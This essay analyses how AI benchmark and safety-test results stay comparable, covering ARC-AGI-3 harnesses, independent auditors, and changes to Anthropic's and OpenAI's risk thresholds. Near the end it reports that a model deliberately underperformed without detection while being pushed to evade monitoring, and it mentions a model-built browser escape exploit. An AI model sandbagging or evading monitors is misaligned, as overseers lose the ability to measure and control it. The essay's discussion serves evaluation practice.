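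The harnesses differ in what they preserve from earlier moves. Suppose a model works out on its fortieth move that a certain button turns a wheel. With the standard harness, the model keeps that insight only if it wrote it in its visible notes, because its private reasoning is gone by the next move. The adapter uses features of OpenAI's API that carry the private reasoning over from one request to the next. It also compacts long conversations by replacing the older part with a summary.

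ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
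| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost slightly less. Each headline score is the best of six. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. OpenAI's embargoed draft also gave the 98.6 figure, so the later change to 99.9 was probably a switch from maximum to high effort. ARC Prize makes only one run per setting, so differences of about a point within the adapter column could be chance.

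The adapter came out of a dispute about Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8 per cent in July. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3 per cent and produced a sixth as much output.

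François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepted general API settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it tolerable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

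### What each harness measures

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so it suits comparisons between developers. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a person can, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Elaborate harnesses are also harder to trust, because a high score can reflect the builders' understanding of a game more than the model's. For example, in a test with Duke University that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one.

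But the same interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, and runs them that way in its own products. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests these models in a way customers rarely use them. Results from the adapter that keeps it are more useful for predicting how well Astra will do at work.

Critics disagreed about how exclusive the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* called it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that any developer can call the features it uses. Both are partly right, because any customer can use these features with OpenAI's models, but Google can't run Gemini through them and would need its own adapter. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that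 OpenAI's adapter carries over, so they can't check what information the model retained.

ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, clearly labeled. That seems right, because the two scores measure different things, and developers who build on Astra can see from the 37-point gap how much performance depends on managing the model's memory well.

### Reporting two configurations side by side

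The labels didn't stop people from mixing the results. The comparison that spread put Astra at 99.9 per cent and Sol at 7.8, a difference of 92 points. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7. The difference is therefore 55 points when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from Astra's change of harness. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had made this mistake.

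The July comparison of Sol with Claude Opus 5 was no better, because both the tasks and the harness differed. Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on hidden games with the standard harness. ARC Prize hasn't fully solved the problem on its own site either. In a copy from 22 November, the text of its *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the harness, and lists GPT-6's 99.95 per cent in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78 per cent.

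An administrator can prevent most of this with a rule in six parts:

1. A score from a developer's configuration appears only next to a standard score for the same checkpoint on the same tasks.
2. The configuration uses only features that the developer offers to all customers and did not build for the test.
3. The same evaluator runs both. If the developer ran one of them, the table marks it.
4. Each configuration has its own name, such as "ARC-AGI-3 Standard" and "ARC-AGI-3 Adapter", and no table or chart uses the bare name.
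5. Charts and rankings compare scores within one configuration. If a model has no score there, its cell stays empty.
6. The evaluator decides before the run which effort level will supply the headline, and publishes the scores and costs for the others too.

The fourth part matters most, because people copy numbers without their footnotes. A reference series should use the standard score. If the standard harness turns out to be unfair, the administrator should revise it as a new version, with an overlap run, rather than replace it with the developer's configuration.

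### A proposal for outside auditors

Developers have changed their settings on tests such as SWE-bench Verified from one release to the next. In 2026, the person who wrote OpenAI's post on that benchmark's faults proposed that outside auditors run every evaluation a developer reports at launch, so that developers would no longer choose the settings. The auditors could be one organisation or several, each with its own field, such as coding or biosecurity.

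A developer would give the auditor access to a checkpoint at least a week before release and list the evaluations it wanted. The auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch. If the developer preferred its own harness, the auditor would run that as well as the standard one and report both numbers. Auditors would ideally be non-profits funded by developers, governments and other donors. No auditor should depend on a single funder or give any developer a seat on its board. Until such bodies exist, developers could agree on shared methods and publish a joint report covering both old and current models.

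The plan handles settings and the number of runs well, but it lets the developer choose which tests to request. It could leave out a test on which its new model got worse. The auditor could prevent this by running a fixed core set of tests on every model and treating the developer's requests as additions. The commitment to publish should also apply even if the developer cancels the launch. Otherwise, a developer could keep a bad result unpublished by withdrawing the model.

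The proposal acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether the public gets the checkpoint that was tested, but an auditor can at least repeat the test after release. If a model scores 75 per cent on 500 tasks before release, the difference between that score and a repeat has a standard error of at most about 2.7 points. A drop of six points would therefore be good evidence that something had changed, though a smaller change could go unnoticed. The auditor should run the repeat from an ordinary customer account, so that the developer can't give the auditor special treatment.

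Mixed funding protects an auditor against pressure from one donor, but not against pressure from several donors with the same interest. If five developers each pay 15 per cent of the budget, any one of them can leave without causing a crisis, but together they pay three quarters of it. The proposal cites financial auditing as a precedent, and American auditing suggests a remedy. The US board that has overseen company auditors since 2002 gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so a company can't cut its contribution after an unwelcome finding.

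### The comparison with crash tests

The proposal's main example is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars in Europe since 1997. Carmakers attacked it at first, claiming the tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is voluntary, and manufacturers now take part because good ratings help them sell cars.

Euro NCAP has made its tests stricter many times, so it labels each rating with the year of the test to keep buyers from comparing stars from different periods. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005 but none when Euro NCAP tested essentially the same design again in 2017, mostly because the test had changed. ARC Prize similarly puts a new number in its benchmark's name whenever it replaces the tasks.

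The comparison is weaker on participation. Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer and crash it whether or not the manufacturer agrees, so refusing to cooperate achieves little. An AI evaluator can do the equivalent only with a released model, and only if the developer sells it access. The proposal's week of early access therefore depends on the developer's consent. The proposal is meant to work by making the first company to submit look honest and its rivals' refusals look suspicious. That may happen, but developers can already publish their own high scores, and buyers have so far accepted them.

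Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures, and a manufacturer that designs for them builds a car that protects people in similar real crashes. A developer that trains on a benchmark's tasks, however, may get a higher score without improving anything else, so an AI evaluator has to keep some tasks secret. European law also sets minimum crash standards for every new car, so Euro NCAP's voluntary rating only has to distinguish between cars that already meet them, while AI evaluations have no comparable minimum to build on.

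### How a developer can put pressure on an evaluator

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but its contract barred Epoch AI from revealing this until the day OpenAI presented o3's score on it. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the secrecy drew wider attention after a contractor complained about it on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

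Outsiders could not check a verbal agreement. The critic Gary Marcus wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly, for instance by generating similar problems from it. When the article came out, OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about its use of the material. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, or that its money changed a score.

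Epoch's main safeguard was a hold-out set, which its later clarification described as 50 problems whose statements OpenAI would receive without the solutions. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, Epoch could suspect that the developer had used the solutions. But the check can detect only a large effect. For a model that scores about 25 per cent, the difference between 50 held-out problems and 250 others has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the gap would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI could also have defeated the check by having its own mathematicians solve the held-out problems.

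Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's funding and access, so readers can judge for themselves. A better contract would have allowed disclosure from the first day, put the ban on training in writing, and kept the statements of the held-out problems secret too.

ARC Prize also takes developers' money. It announced five AI companies as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3 and used the donations to build more games and the software to run them. Its policy doesn't let sponsors see hidden tasks early or have a say over methods or timing. Staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the policy, but not every result. These are good rules, but they don't address the pressure a sponsor can apply by withdrawing its funding.

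Early access is the most useful thing a developer can withdraw from an evaluator, because an evaluator with a result on launch day gets more attention than it would a month later. OpenAI's Astra post quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. An evaluator that expects early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. ARC Prize did, however, publish the less flattering figure of 62.7 per cent on the same day.

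A developer can also refuse to be tested without saying so. ARC Prize sends its hidden games only to providers that agree not to keep any data. This is a sensible protection, but it lets a provider block testing by not agreeing. ARC Prize's table of results has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, and readers can't tell whether that is because of cost, a technical problem, timing or a refusal. Evaluators should explain every missing score for a major model.

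A developer loses nothing by recommending a different test. OpenAI did this when it endorsed SWE-bench Pro, and again in July 2026, when it advised people who compare models to rely on evaluations that use its own API settings. Five weeks later ARC Prize was reporting results with those settings. OpenAI's argument was sound and Chollet accepted it in public, so ARC Prize had good reason to make the change. But it announced the two-harness policy together with Astra's scores, when it already knew which configuration suited the model. The change did less harm than it could have because ARC Prize kept using the standard harness, so anyone who distrusts the adapter can still rely on the standard results.

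### What pledges and laws require

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see which checkpoint was tested and how many runs the company discarded, neither of which is visible from a customer account. But the company can still choose the test version and who can change it, unless the agreement specifies both.

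Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by stating that none were. The law has no rules on benchmark versions, harnesses or the number of attempts.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The accompanying code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. Neither document names a benchmark version or requires anyone to keep one unchanged. The Act's wording may even work against a reference evaluation, because a test that stays the same for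 years will eventually stop reflecting the state of the art.

A law that named one version would risk locking in its flaws, as Parliament's protection of the Retail Prices Index kept a known error in use for years. A safer law would name an independent administrator and require an overlap run whenever that body changes the version. A buyer can specify the version, because a contract lasts only a few years. For the invoice test, the buyer could require a score for the checkpoint that the developer will supply, using version 4-A, all 500 tasks and the standard harness. The buyer would choose the evaluator, who would publish the result within 30 days whether or not the sale went ahead.

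## Keeping tests comparable inside developers' safety frameworks

A buyer can write a test version into a contract, but developers mostly set their own rules for whether they may train or release a dangerous model. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and states which safeguards a model above the threshold needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains that the thresholds were supposed to make companies prepare safeguards faster. If a policy forbids training a model with ability X until safeguards Y are in place, staff have to get Y ready in time.

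One company can write the test, set the threshold, run the model and publish the finding. It benefits from a low score, unlike in a launch post. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, so an edit to one can have effects outside the company.

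### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that does AI research because such AI could speed up every other danger. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's policy updates page.

| Version | Threshold | Test or judgement | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None for AI research, but one for models that can replicate and adapt on their own | Preset tasks, meant to represent two to eight hours of expert work | First version |
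| 2.0, October 2024 | The model can significantly advance AI development | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold | AI progress could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically faster scaling | In February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the lower level | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
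| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic's judgement, explained in regular Risk Reports | One developer can't control the risk from the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | As in 3.0 | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation | As in 3.0 | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

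Version 2.0 dropped preset tests. Anthropic argued that they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In a review published with that version, Anthropic admitted that it had already replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first amending the policy, which it considered ambiguous on the point. It thought the new tasks were a better test of the same standard. It also admitted that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason before answering. Omitting them makes a model look less dangerous in a safety test.

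By February 2026 the lower of the two levels had become hard to judge. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later, and the current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. It does have a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work. Whether a system meets that threshold depends partly on how much people rely on it and what it can access.

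Anthropic explained the rewrite partly by arguing that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends to the whole industry. It had also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and said it could not yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

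The later edits concern what "double" means. Progress compounds, so if AI would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate means improving 81-fold, or making two normal years' progress in one. Version 3.4 also defines the normal rate as the past rate, rather than the rate now expected without AI's help. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 15 points a year with little help from AI, and would now rise by only 7 without it but still rise by 15 with it. AI has more than doubled the current pace, but the pace is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met by this route. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement, but more than half of that year's progress would depend on AI without triggering anything.

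Anthropic requires an external review of its judgement only if a Risk Report covers a model above the same threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A stricter definition of "above" therefore also delays the compulsory review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review earlier.

### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only High and Critical, and OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its work. Both versions mention zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

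| Date | Definition of Critical | Tests and result | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The model finds and exploits zero-days "across all software projects", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | A scorecard that OpenAI planned to update often | Thresholds were "speculative" and open to refinement |
| April 2025 | The first part now covers "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Automated tests with preset marks, combined with judgement | Critical should mean a new kind of threat, and High a large increase in an existing one |
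| August to November 2025 | As in April 2025 | Hacking exercise: GPT-5 27%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% | OpenAI began to plan as though each new model could be High |
| February 2026 | As in April 2025 | First model that OpenAI treated as High | – |
| 7 August 2026 | As in April 2025 | Internal tests and expert assessments: OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra | – |
| 1 September 2026 | As in April 2025 | ExploitBench 100%, a new in-house test and expert-led attacks: Astra is Critical | OpenAI added the new test because answers to the old one might have leaked |

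The figures for 2025 come from the Axios article *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and those for August and September 2026 come from OpenAI's posts *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

The 2025 edit probably made Critical easier to reach, because a model is unlikely to break all software but might break many important systems. The definition of High also changed, from attacking hardened targets to removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger operations. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called that wording vague and raised the concern that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automated their work.

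OpenAI judged Astra by almost the same wording it had published 16 months earlier, which is good for comparability. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the company first said Astra might reach that level, still described the update as a plan.

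The requirements a threshold triggers can change even if the threshold doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and later judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and find that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully. A comparison of two versions of a framework therefore has to cover the required safeguards as well as the thresholds.

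Critical is also OpenAI's highest level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company gave that rating in November 2026 to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists whose predecessor was rated High. The label can't show whether one Critical model is more dangerous than another, so readers need the underlying test scores.

### Three changes that look alike

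From outside, all of these edits can look like a company changing its test. They need different remedies.

A harder test may replace one that models have mastered. The hacking exercise needed a successor soon, because scores rose by 49 points in three months and only 24 points were left. The company may then wrongly apply its old threshold to the new test. Suppose it requires safeguards at 50 per cent, and two older models scored 40 and 60 on the old test but 15 and 30 on the harder one. The line through these points is new = 0.75 × old − 15, so the equivalent threshold on the new test is 22.5 per cent. If the company keeps the threshold at 50, the model that scored 30 appears safe, although its score of 60 on the old test was high enough to require safeguards. An estimate from only two models is rough, but it is better than assuming that 50 means the same on both tests.

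Redefining a threshold changes what the scores mean without changing the scores themselves, so an overlap run can't measure the effect. The company has to decide again whether models it has already assessed meet the threshold, using both the old and the new wording. If each model gets the same verdict under both wordings, the edit has made no practical difference so far.

Expert judgement is the hardest to compare over time, because the next panel may have different members and ask different questions, but it isn't necessarily weaker evidence. For Astra, experts set the model to work on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. That is better evidence of real danger than another point on a benchmark. OpenAI could make the exercise repeatable by saving the unpatched versions of the browser and operating system, and giving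 older and newer models the same targets, tools and time. Anthropic could store the evidence and each assessor's verdict for judgements like those it makes on AI research, and later have new assessors judge the old evidence as well as the new.

### Giving a new in-house test a history

The first score on a new test is hard to interpret until another model has been run on it. OpenAI built its internal version of ExploitBench from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0 per cent, and readers can put that in context because OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which did clearly worse whichever of its two disputed scores is right.

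Running three or four older models instead of one would show whether Astra continued a trend or broke it, and using the same settings for all of them would remove the dispute over Sol's score. The test has only 20 flaws, so a score of 39 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points if the flaws are a fair sample of similar ones. Astra was also tested with the special access that approved security researchers get, so the company has to give older models comparable permissions.

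Tests built from recent flaws also become outdated quickly. Sol and Astra had little chance to learn about these flaws in training, but the training data for a 2027 model may include the repairs. OpenAI would then need a newer set of flaws, and would have to run some of the older models on it so that results from the two sets could be compared.

Safety test scores are also hard to compare over time, because the tests aim to find the most a model can do. OpenAI's framework calls for the best available scaffolds, so each new model may get better tools than the last. That is right for deciding on safeguards, but a rising score then reflects the tools as well as the model. A developer can test each model twice, once with the best tools to decide on safeguards and once with a fixed harness to track the trend.

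### Telling a justified change from a convenient one

The first thing to check is what the developer knew when it made the change. Neither of OpenAI's changes looks convenient for the company. It loosened its definition of Critical long before Astra existed, and the edit later made it easier to apply the stricter rules to OpenAI's own model. It introduced the new ExploitBench after a perfect score on the old one, but still declared Astra Critical.

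Anthropic's record is more mixed. It dropped the threshold for entry-level research just after admitting that it was hard to rule out, and the edits in versions 3.1 and 3.4 both settled an ambiguity in favour of the reading that is harder to meet. But Anthropic disclosed the difficulty itself. It had also already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, much like the report that crossing the threshold would have required, so it gained less from dropping the threshold than the timing suggests. A verdict on its newest models under both the old and new wordings would help most. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, Anthropic would have to justify the edit in terms of risk, not just clearer wording.

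Outside opinion on the rewrite is similarly divided. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group The Midas Project, objects more broadly that companies both write the standards and judge whether they have met them.

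### Trackers of framework changes

Anthropic publishes past versions of its policy, a changelog and, for some versions, a redline that marks every edit. As of May 2026, its list of versions included redlines for the smaller updates 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or the rewrite 3.0. Anthropic's summaries of version 3.1 also differ. On its web page, Anthropic says that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it agrees overall but adds that the edit to the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

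The Midas Project runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Another public tracker, ConductAtlas (2026), automatically saves dated, hashed copies of a page, counts the sentences added, removed or modified, and attaches a summary and a severity label. Its entry for 11 August 2026 covers the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document with its own description of cyber risks. One of the eight sentences had changed because OpenAI was featuring a different article. In September, ConductAtlas recorded the removal of a "Loading…" message.

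The tracker correctly labelled both changes as minor, but such a tool can miss important ones. Eight sentences can't be the whole framework, which OpenAI publishes as a separate file. A tracker has to cover that file as well, or a new threshold could appear without an alert. Somebody also has to read the changes to the thresholds, because a tracker can't determine whether a one-word edit, such as "all" to "many", matters.

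### A practical minimum

A developer can keep its safety tests comparable with three habits, none of which requires it to freeze its whole framework.

1. **Keep one old test running beside its replacement.** The developer runs it on every new model for at least two years, with the old harness, even if scores are near the maximum. An unexpected drop is then a warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without detection. If a successor to a model with 100 per cent on ExploitBench scored 70, the developer would have to find out whether the run had failed or the model was holding back.
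2. **Publish earlier models' results on the new test.** At least three older models should take it, including some on each side of the threshold if they exist. The developer uses them to set the new mark before it runs its newest model.
3. **Log every change to a threshold, to the required safeguards or to the way the company decides.** Each entry gives the old and new wording, the date, the reason, who approved it, and the verdict on recent models under both wordings. For OpenAI's 2025 edit, the entry would place "across all software projects" beside "many hardened real-world critical systems", state that the new bar is probably lower, and give the cyber rating of its latest models by each definition.
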